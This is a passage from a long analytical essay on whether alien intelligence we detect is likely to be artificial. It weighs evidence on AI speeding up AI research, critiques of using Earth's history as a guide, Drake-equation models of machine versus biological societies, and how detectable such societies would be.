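If AI does a fifth of the work ten times as fast, the whole project runs only 1.2 times as fast. If it does half the work ten times as fast, the project runs 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not more than double the speed, because people would still have to do the other half. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might be doing a great deal of work just to keep progress steady.

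The situation may also have changed, since the October report covered only Argon, the first of the four models, and Kavukcuoglu was looking back on all four. Both sources have reasons to slant their answers, because evidence of rapid self-improvement is a danger sign in a safety report but makes the company look good in a newspaper interview. The report deserves more weight because it answers a precise question about the overall pace, while "a major factor" is vague.

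Another company, Anthropic, provides better evidence of a speed-up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

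*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace of progress, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

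That estimate could easily be too high. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly.

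OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments than they did a year ago, but the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code or the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examines where the company's coding agents still perform unevenly.

Machines have begun to help build their successors, and at one leading company they may have nearly doubled the pace, but they have not taken over the design work. AI also started to speed up AI research while people were still arguing about whether it could think, whereas Shostak expected a thinking machine first and self-improvement afterwards.

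Improvements in software make his five-year jump less outlandish than Moore's law alone would suggest. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling by 5 to 10 times a year, the budget that runs one machine today will run seven billion of them in 10 to 14 years. Doubling that pace would shorten that to 5 to 7 years. But this assumes that the fastest rates measured so far, which cover only a few years, will hold through a seven-billion-fold fall in price. Even then, the copies of one mind would not necessarily outthink the same number of different people.

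### Was Shostak right for his own reasons?

Shostak was right about the part that matters most for SETI, since people have built machines with general ability little more than a century after they built radios. He predicted this when most AI programs could do only one thing. He was also less sure than his slogans suggest. Smithsonian magazine's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* reported that in 2015 he told an astrobiology conference in Chicago that AI researchers expected machines to overtake us in 20 to 50 years, and admitted that his was "a very speculative talk". That forecast runs from 2035 to 2065, and it now looks too slow for general ability, though not yet for overtaking us at everything.

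His reasons held up less well. Computing per dollar did keep growing at nearly the rate he quoted, and without that growth nobody could have afforded to train these systems. But the graph gave the wrong year for a desktop to match a brain, and matching the brain's computing power did not determine when general AI arrived. It arrived some fifteen years after the first supercomputer that could probably match a brain, and several years before $1,000 would buy the same power. The software caught up because researchers found that a fairly simple learning method keeps improving with more data and computing, and investors then paid for enormous amounts of both.

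A different society might have found the learning method later, or declined to pay for it. If spending had stayed at its 2023 level, there would have been a quarter to a third fewer doublings in progress since then, which would delay a thinking machine by years. The interval between radio and thinking machines would stretch to thousands of years only if a society missed the method altogether, or decided not to use it and kept to that decision.

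## Can Earth's history tell us about other societies?

Shostak's estimate of a few centuries between radio and thinking machines applies to other societies only "if we're any example", and Earth is the only example anyone has. Critics call this the N = 1 problem, where N is the number of cases in a sample. One case is enough to prove that radio sometimes leads to thinking machines, but measuring how widely societies differ takes at least two.

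Many SETI researchers also use Earth's history as a guide to other societies. John Elliott, then at Leeds Metropolitan University, told BBC News in 2010 that the way our technology is advancing is "probably a good indicator" of how other civilisations would have progressed. Olev Vinn, writing in the journal *Cosmos and History*, traces the habit to 1959, when the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested looking for narrowband radio signals. According to Vinn, their proposal relied on advanced beings sharing our technological trajectory and our interest in communicating. But an ordinary radio search requires only that some societies have invented radio. Shostak's argument also depends on how long they then took to build thinking machines, which is a much stronger claim to base on one planet's history.

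### Schneider's short window observation

Schneider made Shostak's claim a named premise, the short window observation, in her essay for the 2015 symposium, which the SETI Institute published alongside his. The premise is that once a society can get in touch with the cosmos, it is only a few hundred years from changing "from biology to AI".

Schneider cites recent human history as support. When she wrote, humans had been sending radio signals for about 120 years and exploring space for about 50, and people were already surrounded by phones and laptops. Surgeons were putting implants in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, had begun developing implants to regulate conditions such as arthritis and depression through the nervous system. Schneider thought people would probably have internet connections wired into their brains in less than 50 years.

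Shostak regards implants as a passing stage, so Schneider reaches a similar interval by a different route. Their intervals also end at different points, Shostak's with the first thinking machine and Schneider's only when the society itself has stopped being biological.

Schneider raises the N = 1 objection herself, but replies that discounting the human case would be unwise, since ours is the only civilisation we know of and "we had better learn from it". She adds that it is no great leap to suppose other civilisations will develop technologies to advance their intelligence and survival, especially if they evolved under pressures like those on Earth.

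She is right that one case is better than none. When guessing the interval for an unknown society, "about as long as ours" is a better answer than a random number. But her remark about intelligence and survival supports only a claim about the direction in which societies develop, not how fast they do so. Writing and medicine also serve those ends, and people had both for thousands of years before they had radio. A society could keep improving itself in such ways for a very long time without building a thinking machine.

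### Döbler and the common path

In *The concept of developmental relativity*, the psychologist Niklas Döbler (2020) questions SETI's frequent assumption that societies converge in behaviour and technology. Even if they do converge, he argues, two societies can communicate only if their technologies match at the same time, and they need not develop uniformly. He suggests that such mismatches might explain why we have heard from nobody. In *SETI in 2020*, a review of the year's papers, Wright (2021) describes Döbler as finding the assumption of a common path "problematic".

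Societies can be at different stages because they started at different times or develop at different speeds. Different starting times support Shostak's argument, since a society that invented radio a million years ago has had ample time to build thinking machines. The astronomer Martin Rees, who chaired the symposium with Paul Davies, thought it highly unlikely that the key stages would be synchronised, and pointed out that life around an older star could have a head start of a billion years or more.

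*Impact of technological synchronicity on prospects for CETI* (2011) argues that rapid progress also makes a match in technology less likely. For eavesdropping on leaked signals, it calculates that the Galaxy must now hold at least 138 to 4,991 Earth-like civilisations to give a 95% chance of matching technology within 20 years. Shostak can accept this, because he claims that the technological stage passes quickly.

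The main threat to Shostak's argument is that societies may develop at different speeds. Döbler returned to the subject with Carbon in *Inferring their minds and analysing our beliefs* (2024), where they reject the idea of an "inevitable unilineal evolutionary track", a phrase they take from the historian Rebecca Charbonneau. Their example is Michael Hart's 1975 argument that since humans colonise, at least one other species probably would too. As nobody had colonised the Galaxy, Hart concluded that there were no extraterrestrials. Döbler and Carbon object that "possibility is not probability" and that the urge to explore varies even among humans.

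Our own path seems more inevitable than it was because people who know how a story ended tend to forget the accidents along the way. Computers could have come before radio, reversing the sequence that Shostak found hard to avoid. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, some sixty years before radio, but never managed to build it. If he had, the interval between radio and AI might have been much shorter. It might also have been longer without the Second World War, when engineers built several of the first electronic computers to break codes and calculate artillery tables. A more peaceful society with the same vacuum tubes might have taken longer to build them.

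Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, makes a related criticism of the whole field. During the Cold War, SETI scientists worried that civilisations destroy themselves with nuclear weapons, and at a US–Soviet conference in 1971 one astronomer proposed announcing our presence by exploding both countries' arsenals in space. Now that people are anxious about AI, SETI scientists expect to find AI, and Charbonneau mentions Shostak's timing argument as an example. A fashionable worry can still be correct, and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky listed artificial beings among the possibly fatal crises of a civilisation in 1965. But the pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that every society will develop the technology currently in the news.

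Much like Schneider, Döbler and Carbon see no reason to discard Earth's example, since it is the only case of life we have. They propose working out which conditions a behaviour requires and then asking whether aliens would meet those conditions.

Their test supports Shostak more than one might expect. They argue that a species whose technology we could detect must be skilled at manipulating materials, and that it very probably coordinates its work and passes on knowledge. Shostak adds curiosity, which a species needs to discover the laws of nature that a transmitter uses. These are most of the traits needed to build a computer. Earth is therefore probably a better guide to societies with radio than to life in general, because the ability to build a transmitter rules out most of the ways aliens could differ from us. But a species with that ability may not want machines to calculate for it,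 or may not be rich enough to train a large AI system.

### Is the transition universal?

Wright's review also covers a paper that seems to take the opposite view to Döbler's. In Wright's summary, Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019) argue in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology and SETI?* that the Singularity, when computers overtake the human brain, is "both nigh and universal".

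Wright's word "universal" is stronger than anything in the paper. Gale and colleagues call the Singularity "inevitable", but they are talking about Earth. They write only that some other civilisations have probably had more time than us and "might have long passed" their own Singularity. They also allow that life elsewhere may have evolved at a different rate.

Their evidence also comes entirely from Earth. They cite programs that beat people at chess, Go and poker, and they expect quantum computers to take over once transistors can shrink no further. The general AI systems of 2026 run on ordinary chips, so the prediction for Earth has held up better than the reasoning about quantum computers. None of this answers Döbler, because human achievements can't show that aliens would repeat them.

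Evolutionary biology offers a better argument. Unrelated species often evolve similar traits, as birds and bats did with wings. *SETI in the Light of Cosmic Convergent Evolution* (2013) extends this to other planets, arguing that natural selection operates everywhere and produces similarly adapted life in similar biospheres. According to the paper, convergence on intelligence and technological communication has been one of SETI's main tenets from the beginning. The paper treats convergence between cultures, for instance in their scientific abilities, as a separate question.

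Human history allows a small test of that. People in several regions took up farming independently, and in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica their descendants invented writing. By archaeologists' rough dates, writing came about six or seven thousand years after farming in each of these places. People in New Guinea and the Andes had also farmed for thousands of years, but they had no writing when Europeans arrived, although the Incas kept records on knotted cords.

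Several societies developed farming independently, so we can compare them, but nobody can do the same for radio and computers. By 1900 the telegraph connected most of the world, so engineers everywhere worked from the same science. The early farmers were also all human, which makes them a poor sample of what aliens might do.

### How long it takes and how many finish

Shostak's claim about typical societies depends on what fraction of societies with radio ever build thinking machines, and on how long it takes those that succeed. Earth's history is much more relevant to the length of time than to the fraction.

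In a simple model, which comes from neither Shostak nor his critics, a society with radio has a constant chance a of building AI in any year and a constant chance c of collapsing. The share of societies that build AI before they collapse is a/(a + c), and those that succeed take 1/(a + c) years on average. The societies that succeed can therefore do so quickly even if most collapse first. The table gives three combinations of a and c.

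| Average wait for AI if nothing interferes | Average wait for collapse | Share that build AI | Average interval in those that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 years | Never happens | 100% | 130 years |
| 1,000 years | 150 years | 13% | 130 years |
| 10,000 years | 132 years | 1.3% | 130 years |

Where collapse is common, slow societies collapse before they can build thinking machines, so only the quick ones succeed. In all three cases, people in a society that had succeeded would find an interval of about 130 years between radio and thinking machines. They could not tell from that interval whether success was typical or happened in only one society in 77.

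Davies describes a larger version of this trap in his symposium essay. Carl Sagan argued that life must be likely to arise because it appeared so soon after the Earth became habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose intelligence requires several steps, each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where every step happens in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. Earth's habitable period runs from about 3.8 billion years ago to 800 million years from now, and five such steps divide it into six gaps of nearly 800 million years. Life would therefore appear early on any planet where intelligence evolves, even if almost no planets have life.

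This affects Shostak's argument less than Sagan's, because astronomy requires life but not AI. Shostak himself was doing astronomy without AI in 2009. If humanity had been unable to build thinking machines, people would still have been around to record the failure. Earth's success is therefore evidence that societies with radio can usually build them. It is much weaker evidence that such societies tend to avoid collapse, because if humanity had destroyed itself in the 1960s, nobody would be here to record it.

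### Societies that stop short

A society might have radio and never build computers. People broadcast for decades before they had electronic computers, and transmitters don't need them. Döbler and Carbon stress that human problems and solutions are not universal. Aliens would have had less reason to mechanise arithmetic if they were naturally good at it, or if they had no wars and little commerce. Such a society would be the worst case for Shostak's argument, because it could keep broadcasting for a very long time and still be biological.

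Technology in general might also stall. *Is there a universal limit to technological development?* (2024) argues that no civilisation can advance much beyond our current level. It relies on the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that we are nothing special. Shostak makes the same assumption but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because he treats our history as typical and expects it to continue, whereas the paper treats our present level as typical of where civilisations end up.

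The paper's version is weaker because a society that is still advancing quickly is a poor guide to where societies stop advancing. In the review, Wright also mentions Milan Ćirković and Amedeo Balbi's 2020 objection that being typical in time is not a well-defined idea. A limit slightly above today's technology would come too late to prevent general AI, though it might stop machines from improving themselves much further.

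Collapse would also cut the interval short. Rees thought there might be a bottleneck at our own stage, when intelligent life acquires powerful technology. Garrett (2024) proposes that AI is the "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops most civilisations from lasting. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) credits the term to Robin Hanson. Garrett suggests that superintelligent AI arrives before a civilisation is securely established on more than one planet, so technical civilisations typically last less than 200 years.

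Garrett doesn't dispute the short interval, since his filter works only if AI arrives at least as soon as Shostak says. A society that collapses also stops transmitting, so its biological phase after radio is still brief. But collapse reduces the number of societies that reach a machine phase, which affects the share of machines among the aliens we might detect.

Finally, a society could decide not to build thinking machines. People have shown some restraint with cloning. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned human. But a ban on AI would have to last a very long time to weaken Shostak's argument. If it has a 1% chance of failing in any year, it will last 100 years on average, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. For that chance to be even, the annual risk must be below 0.07%.

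Such a low risk is hard to imagine among rival states, each of which fears that another will go first. It is more plausible if an alien is "a single integrated intelligence" and not a society of individuals, as Rees suggested it might be, because it would then have nobody to race against.

### What one finished case is worth

If all societies are alike in one respect, we can roughly estimate how much a single completed interval from radio to thinking machines should change our expectations. The calculation below is also an illustration, and neither Shostak nor Schneider makes it.

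Suppose that every society with radio has the same chance r of building AI in any year, and that none collapses or gives up. We don't know r, so we need a starting assumption, or prior. The usual choice for an unknown rate weights each value by 1/r. This prior makes an average wait of 100 to 1,000 years as likely as one of 1 million to 10 million years.

The probability density for Earth taking t years is r × e^(−rt). Multiplying by the prior leaves e^(−rt), which becomes t × e^(−rt) once the probabilities add up to one. Another society takes longer than x years with probability e^(−rx). Averaging that over all values of r gives

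chance of taking longer than x years = t/(t + x).

Half of all societies would therefore take longer than Earth did, and about 9% would take more than ten times as long. If today's AI counts as a thinking machine, Earth's interval from radio to thinking machines, t, is about 125 years.

| Length of another society's interval | Chance that it takes longer |
|---|---|
| 125 years | 50% |
| 300 years | 29% |
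| 1,000 years | 11% |
| 10,000 years | 1.2% |
| 1 million years | 0.01% |

On these assumptions, most societies would build thinking machines within a few centuries of getting radio, although more than a quarter would need over 300 years. The slow ones would raise the average to about 1,100 years, even if no society could take more than a million.

A constant rate is not very realistic, because nobody could have built AI in the first year of radio. Societies must invent computers first, and the total wait for two inventions is more predictable than the wait for one. If computers and then AI arrive at the same unknown rate, the chance that another society takes more than ten times as long as Earth falls from 9% to about 2%.

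The same method fails if Earth has not yet built a thinking machine. In 2009, 109 years after Shostak's starting date, people knew only that the interval was longer than 109 years. The probability of that is e^(−rt), where t is 109 years. Multiplying it by the prior gives e^(−rt)/r, which grows without limit as r approaches zero. Its total over all values of r is infinite, so it cannot be turned into a probability distribution.

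Ruling out very long waits makes an estimate possible, but the estimate depends on the longest average wait allowed. If that limit is a million years, the data of 2009 give a 47% chance that another society needs more than 10,000 years. If it is ten billion years, the chance is 74%. With a completed interval of 125 years, the chance is about 1% under either limit. In 2009, therefore, Earth's history could not show that the interval was short anywhere, and Shostak's argument depended on his forecast that people would soon build a thinking machine. Schneider's version still depends on a forecast, because human society has not yet changed from biology to AI.

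All these figures assume that every society shares Earth's rate, which Döbler and other critics deny. If each society has its own rate, Earth's 125 years measures only Earth's rate and can't be used to estimate how much the others vary. Earth's history would be the same even if some societies had a rate of zero because they had no use for computers.

Earth's one success does at least make it unlikely that almost all societies with radio fail to build thinking machines. Suppose Earth is a random pick from these societies, and that beforehand every share of successful societies, from none to all, was equally likely. After one success, the expected share is two-thirds, and the chance that fewer than a tenth succeed is only 1%. Someone who began by thinking small shares more likely, weighting each share s by 1/s, would put that chance at 10%.

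## If the interval is short, will the aliens we detect be machines?

Even if other societies build thinking machines within a few centuries of inventing radio, astronomers could still be more likely to hear from the makers than from the machines. Few societies might get that far, the machines might not last, or they might send out nothing a telescope can pick up.

### The machines' share

The reasoning behind the Drake equation can also count biological and machine societies separately. Suppose R societies in the Galaxy invent radio each year and stay biological for an average of B years afterwards. At any time there are then R × B biological societies with radio. If a fraction f of societies go on to a machine phase lasting M years on average, there are also R × f × M machine societies. Telescopes may not find the two kinds equally easily, so let d be how detectable a machine society is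 compared with a biological one. The share of detectable societies that are machines is

f·d·M ÷ (B + f·d·M).

R cancels out, so the share is the same in a crowded Galaxy and a nearly empty one. A high share means that any signal we detect would probably come from a machine, but it doesn't make detecting one more likely.

With B = 300 years, f = 1% and d = 1, one society in a hundred reaches a machine phase, and its machines are as easy to detect as their makers were. If the machines last a million years, f·d·M is 10,000 years and machines make up 10,000/10,300, or 97%, of the aliens we detect. Shostak could therefore be right about the aliens we detect even if 99% of societies never reach a machine phase. But if the machines last 10,000 years, Drake's guess for L, f·d·M is only 100 years and the share drops to 25%, even though the interval between radio and AI is just as short.

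The next table starts from the 97% example and changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Machine share |
|---|---|
| None (B = 300 years, f = 1%, d = 1, M = 1 million years) | 97% |
| B rises to 3,000 years | 77% |
| M falls to 10,000 years | 25% |
| f falls to 0.01% | 25% |
| d falls to 1% | 25% |
| d falls to 0.1% | 3% |

Among the societies we could detect, the ratio of machine societies to biological ones is f·d·M/B, so a tenfold change in any of the four variables changes the ratio tenfold. In practice B often matters less because people disagree about it less. Shostak says a few centuries and Dick allows a few thousand years, whereas guesses at M run from a century to billions of years, d could be close to zero, and we can infer little about f from one planet's history. B still matters when machine societies don't greatly outnumber biological ones. If machine societies last only 10,000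 years, raising B to 3,000 years cuts their share from 25% to 3%.

### Do the machines last?

Shostak expects M to be enormous because machines can repair themselves. *ET machines sought by astronomer* quotes him as saying that they have "no obvious limits to the length of their existence". But self-repair protects only against ageing. A machine could still lose a war, suffer an accident or shut itself down. If the risk is the same every year, machines will last a million years on average only if that risk is one in a million. For machines to make up just half of the detectable societies in the example, M must be 30,000 years, which requires an annual risk of one in 30,000.

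Astronomers have a reason to expect long-lived senders even if none are machines. Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, simulated a million signs of technology within 1,000 light-years of the Earth. They let the signs last up to a billion years, with each order of magnitude of duration equally likely, and kept only those whose light would be reaching us now. Nearly all of these lasted a million years or more, because the light from a short-lived one has usually passed the Earth already or has yet to arrive. For one sign to be detectable today, about ten million must have occurred in that volume over the Galaxy's history if each lasts 1,000 years (roughly one for every star), but ten are enough if each lasts a billion years.

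In another of their models, most technologies disappear early, but the risk of disappearing falls the longer a technology lasts, as might happen after a change from biology to machines. The median duration is about 800 years, and about 1% last longer than a million years. That is close to the example in which machines have a 97% share. However, Balbi and Ćirković assume the falling risk, so the result is not evidence that machines are durable. They also stress that a signal can outlast its sender. An astronomer might detect a beacon whose builders, biological or otherwise, died out long ago.

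Long-lived signals could also be so rare that we are unlikely to detect one. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, point out that a transmitter uses more energy the longer it runs, so short transmissions should be more common than long ones. They assumed that the probability density of a signal lasting L years is proportional to L^(−α), where a larger α makes long signals rarer. When α is between 1 and 2, the signals we detect are still likely to be very long-lived. When α is 3, a detected signal has a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years. Nobody has data on α. Shostak's argument requires it to be low for machines, which is plausible if they have plenty of energy and some reason to keep transmitting.

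### Older doesn't have to mean artificial

*SETI in 2020* credited another paper with rigorously justifying the expectation that the first society we contact will be older than ours. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, assumed that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, with many short lives and a few very long ones. They then assumed that the chance of detecting a society is proportional to its lifetime L. If the average lifetime is τ, the lifetimes of detected societies have the density

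L × e^(−L/τ) ÷ τ²,

which has an average of 2τ. Their comparison is with an old forest, where trees over a thousand years old might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow but 10% of those standing.

Since nobody knows τ, they estimated it from the one fact available, that humanity has survived to its present age. The society we detect is probably older than ours if the largest value of τ they allow is more than about 2.7 times our own age. If we count our age as the century or so that we have had radio, that limit only has to exceed about 270 years.

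This supports Shostak's belief that we are likely to be the younger society. It gives less support to his belief that the older one will be machines, because a society can be older than ours and still be biological. In the same model, the chance that a detected society is more than 300 years old is e^(−300/τ), which is 33% if τ is 270 years, 74% if τ is 1,000 years and 97% if τ is 10,000 years. So even if every society turns into machines after exactly 300 years, lifetimes must average at least 433 years for machines to make up half of the detections.

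The forest comparison can also work against Shostak. B is an average over all societies with radio, including any that never build thinking machines, and a few very old biological ones could raise it greatly. Suppose 1% of societies stay biological for a million years and the rest for 300. B is then about 10,300 years. If another 1% become machines that last a million years, the machines' share is just under half. The typical interval is still 300 years, but the old biological societies are as easy to find as the old machines.

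Kipping and colleagues say their conclusion would reverse if societies became so much harder to detect with age that long-lived ones were less likely to be found overall. Contact would then probably be with a younger society. They thought this unlikely, since human plans for space mining, solar power and satellites would make us more conspicuous in new ways even as our radio leakage falls.

### De Visscher's simulation

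De Visscher (2020), a chemical engineer at Concordia University in Montreal, made the most direct attempt to compare the two kinds of intelligence. In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, he ran the Drake equation once for biological societies and once for artificial intelligences. Since most of the factors are unknown, he used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each one at random from a wide range and repeating the calculation at least 100,000 times. The fraction of life-bearing planets that produce intelligence, for example, ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

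He treats building an AI that can signal across space as a second step, as hard as the first step of developing interstellar communication. That would give the typical society about a one in ten chance of succeeding, but his results seem to reflect a lower chance. When he gives both kinds of intelligence the same lifetimes, the biological numbers are about 100 times the artificial ones at the bottom, middle and top of the range, as if f were 1%.

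In De Visscher's base case, the average lifetime of a society can be anything from 100 years to 10 billion, with a median of 1,000 years for biological societies and a million years for artificial ones. The median run has 0.46 detectable biological societies in the Galaxy and 0.68 artificial ones. De Visscher also tried giving biological societies the same lifetimes as artificial ones, and giving artificial societies a median lifetime of 100 million years.

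His headline percentages depend on a rule that classes the Galaxy as artificial if a run contains more than one artificial intelligence, however many biological societies it also contains. He defends the rule by supposing that machines would spread much faster, jumping perhaps tens of thousands of light-years at a time and then filling in the space around each landing point. He may be right, but the rule builds the machines' dominance into the result.

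The last column of the table shows how often machine societies outnumber biological ones when the rule isn't applied. Lifetimes are drawn independently from his ranges, with f at 1%. Applying the two-hurdle rule as he states it would raise these figures by up to 12 percentage points.

| Scenario | Galaxy classed as artificial | Classed as biological | Universe classed as artificial | Machines outnumber biology |
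|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 48% | 16% | 99.5% | 51% |
| Equal lifetimes | 48% | 29% | 99.5% | 28% |
| Long-lived machines | 75% | 3% | 99.97% | 78% |

In the remaining runs, the Galaxy has neither kind. Wright summarised the paper as arguing that artificial intelligences should outnumber biological ones in the Galaxy. When both kinds have equal lifetimes, the artificial ones usually don't outnumber the biological ones, but De Visscher still classes 48% of galaxies as artificial and 29% as biological.

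De Visscher's simulation is also unfair to Shostak in that it lets biological societies last for up to 10 billion years, whereas Shostak thinks their time is nearly over once they have radio. If B is fixed at 300 years and everything else in the last column stays as in the base case, machines outnumber biology in 69% of runs. With B at 3,000 years, they do so in 57%. A tenfold error in Shostak's interval therefore lowers the share by only 12 percentage points, because the uncertainty about M covers eight powers of ten.

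Even where De Visscher's machines dominate, radio astronomers are unlikely to detect them. He uses them to explain why we have heard nothing. He expects them to be uninterested in us and to regard stray signals as a waste of resources, so their messages never reach us. That makes d close to zero in the formula.

### Would we notice them?

Shostak concedes much the same point in his essay for the SETI Institute. He suggests that a machine might keep distant backup copies of itself and send them updates in narrow beams, which our instruments would be unlikely to intercept. He thinks the cleverest machines might avoid attention, since one measure of intelligence is the ability to foresee danger. A machine might also lack its makers' curiosity and spend its time on entertainment. He admits that his ideas about machine behaviour "promise little" assurance that machines would want to be found.

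A weaker transmitter, like a smaller telescope, reduces the volume of space that a search can cover. Kipping (2025), in *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, takes detectability to be proportional to transmitter power raised to the exponent 3/2. If machines transmit with a tenth of their makers' power, d is about 3%, which lowers the 97% share to about half. If they transmit with a hundred times their makers' power, d is 1,000, and almost any signal would come from them.

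Silence between transmissions also lowers d. A machine that transmits one year in a hundred, at the same power as its makers, has a d of 1%. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) makes a similar correction for societies that repeatedly collapse and recover, counting only the time they are detectable instead of their whole lifetime.

The first aliens we detect may not be typical. Fewer than 1% of stars are giants, but giants are so bright that they make up about a third of the stars visible to the naked eye. Kipping expects the first aliens we find to be unusually loud too, and possibly in a brief, unstable phase. The brightest signal humanity could produce at present would come from a global nuclear war. If biological societies often end that way, we might detect one as it destroys itself and miss thousands of quiet machines.

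The most serious challenge on detectability comes from someone who accepts most of Shostak's premises. In 2024 Michael Garrett had suggested that AI destroys most civilisations. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, argues instead that AI makes them advance so fast that we lose sight of them. He represents a society's technology by a single number, K, which grows exponentially at a rate α. We can detect the society only while K lies between a minimum, below which its signals are too weak, and a maximum, above which it uses methods we don't know how to look for. The time it spends between them is

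τ_d = (1/α) × ln(K_max/K_min).

Garrett guesses that K_max is a million times K_min. Since a millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, a society stays detectable for about 20 times its doubling time.

| Pace of technology | Doubling time | Time detectable |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 100 years | about 2,000 years |
| Mid-to-late twentieth century | 25 years | about 500 years |
| Early AI | 5 years | about 100 years |
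| Self-improving machines | 1 year or less | about 20 years or less |

A larger range for K makes little difference. Even if K_max were 10^15 times K_min, the window would be only two and a half times as long.

On these figures, a machine society might last a million years and be detectable for 20 of them, so d × M in the share formula is 20 years. With B at 300 years, machines would make up only 6% of detectable societies even if every society with radio became machines. If 1% did, the share would be about one in 1,500. The faster machines improve, the smaller their share, so the rapid self-improvement that Shostak relies on to make machines dominant would also make them hard to find. Garrett concludes that searches are biased towards societies that advance slowly.

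His best evidence is our own radio. From about 1930 to 1990, a small number of powerful, narrowband transmitters dominated the Earth's emissions. Since then, as Garrett (2026) recounts in *SETI's blind spot*, billions of weak, broadband devices have replaced them. Most searches look for signals of the older kind. In his essay, Shostak calls the general argument that advanced societies will be too efficient to leak radio "highly parochial" because it rests on a century of human experience. He has a point, but his own estimate of the radio-to-AI interval rests on the same century.

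The weak part of Garrett's model is K_max. The model gives no mathematical reason why a society that improves its technology a millionfold should disappear, and it might instead become brighter. Garrett acknowledges that an advanced AI could build very powerful beacons and that some structures might stay visible for millions of years. A few such exceptions could greatly increase the machines' share. Suppose every society becomes machines, and one machine society in a thousand leaves a beacon that transmits for a million years. That adds 1,000 years to the average detectable time and raises the machines' share from 6% to 77%. If only 1% of societies become machines, beacons at the same rate bring the share to only 3%.

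### "Winner take all"

The count would also change if the first machine in a region outcompeted all later ones. Shostak thinks this "winner take all" situation is possible because a self-improving machine goes through a great many generations in a time that is short for the Galaxy.

If the winner absorbs or suppresses every rival, the number of machine societies no longer grows with f and M. With one new radio society a year and B at 300 years, the Galaxy has about 300 biological societies and one machine society. With d = 1, the machine society's share is 0.3%, however long it lasts. For the first signal to be as likely to come from the machine society as from all the biological ones combined, the machine society would have to be 300 times as detectable as a typical biological society. By Kipping's rule, its transmitter would have to be about 45 times as powerful.

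A single machine society could have many transmitters. Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Case for Technosignatures* that technology can spread far beyond the planet where it began. When they wrote, the solar system had one planet with detectable life but four with radio transmitters, because space probes were orbiting Venus, Mars and Jupiter. A machine society with a transmitter in each of several thousand star systems would be by far the most likely source of a signal, even though it counted as only one society. In that case, most of the intelligence in the universe could be artificial, as Shostak claims, even if most societies were biological. Schneider similarly writes, in the same SETI Institute collection, that even if most alien civilisations turn out to be biological, the most intelligent ones may not be.

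The winner might also prevent biological societies from arising, which would raise the machines' share to 100%. Ours did arise, so either no such machine has reached us or it leaves biology alone. De Visscher expects machines to leave biology alone because they would see a biological society as neither a threat nor a resource. But he thinks two machines would merge if they met, which would also lead to a single machine, though without conflict.

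A head start would not necessarily last. If two machines improve at the same exponential rate, the later one stays behind by the same number of years. But if progress slows as machines approach physical limits, a possibility Garrett lists among the caveats to his own model, late arrivals can catch up. Shostak also considers a slowdown, suggesting that a machine's yearly gains might eventually become small compared with what it already knows. Machines would then have time to exchange information across interstellar distances before it went out of date, and might form societies. With one new radio society a year, f at 1% and M at a million years, this scenario gives about 10,000 machine societies in the Galaxy, whereas "winner take all" might leave one.

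## How have other SETI researchers responded, and has the search changed?

In 2010 Shostak told BBC News that SETI could spend "at least a few percent" of its time on directions that look unpromising for biology but might suit machines. He thought machines would be interested only in matter and energy, so he suggested searching around hot young stars and at the centres of galaxies. *Looking for E.T.?*, a Space.com report on his proposals, adds black holes, neutron stars and Bok globules, which are small, cold, dense clouds of gas and dust.

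The change would barely slow the search. Shostak's latest date for examining the millionth star requires the number of stars examined to double every 2.7 years, and at that pace giving up 3% of the observing time would delay the millionth star by about six weeks. It is harder to decide which places to observe with that 3%.

### Energy or cold

A computer turns practically all the energy it uses into heat, so a machine needs a supply of energy and somewhere to put the heat. In his essay for the SETI Institute, Shostak assumes that machines want as much computation as possible and will settle where they can meet both needs. Gas spiralling into a black hole can release roughly ten times as much energy per kilogram as nuclear fusion, and sometimes far more. The hottest stars shine hundreds of thousands of times as brightly as the Sun, but they burn out within a few million years, so a machine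 that relied on one would soon have to move. According to Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023), Clément Vidal has explored close pairs of stars as another site where a civilisation might mine energy.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković and his co-author Robert Bradbury had already argued in 2006 for the cold outskirts of the Galaxy. The reasoning of Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, starts from the minimum energy that a computer needs to process a bit of information. This minimum rises with temperature, so an amount of energy E, used at temperature T, pays for at most

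E / (kT ln 2) bits,

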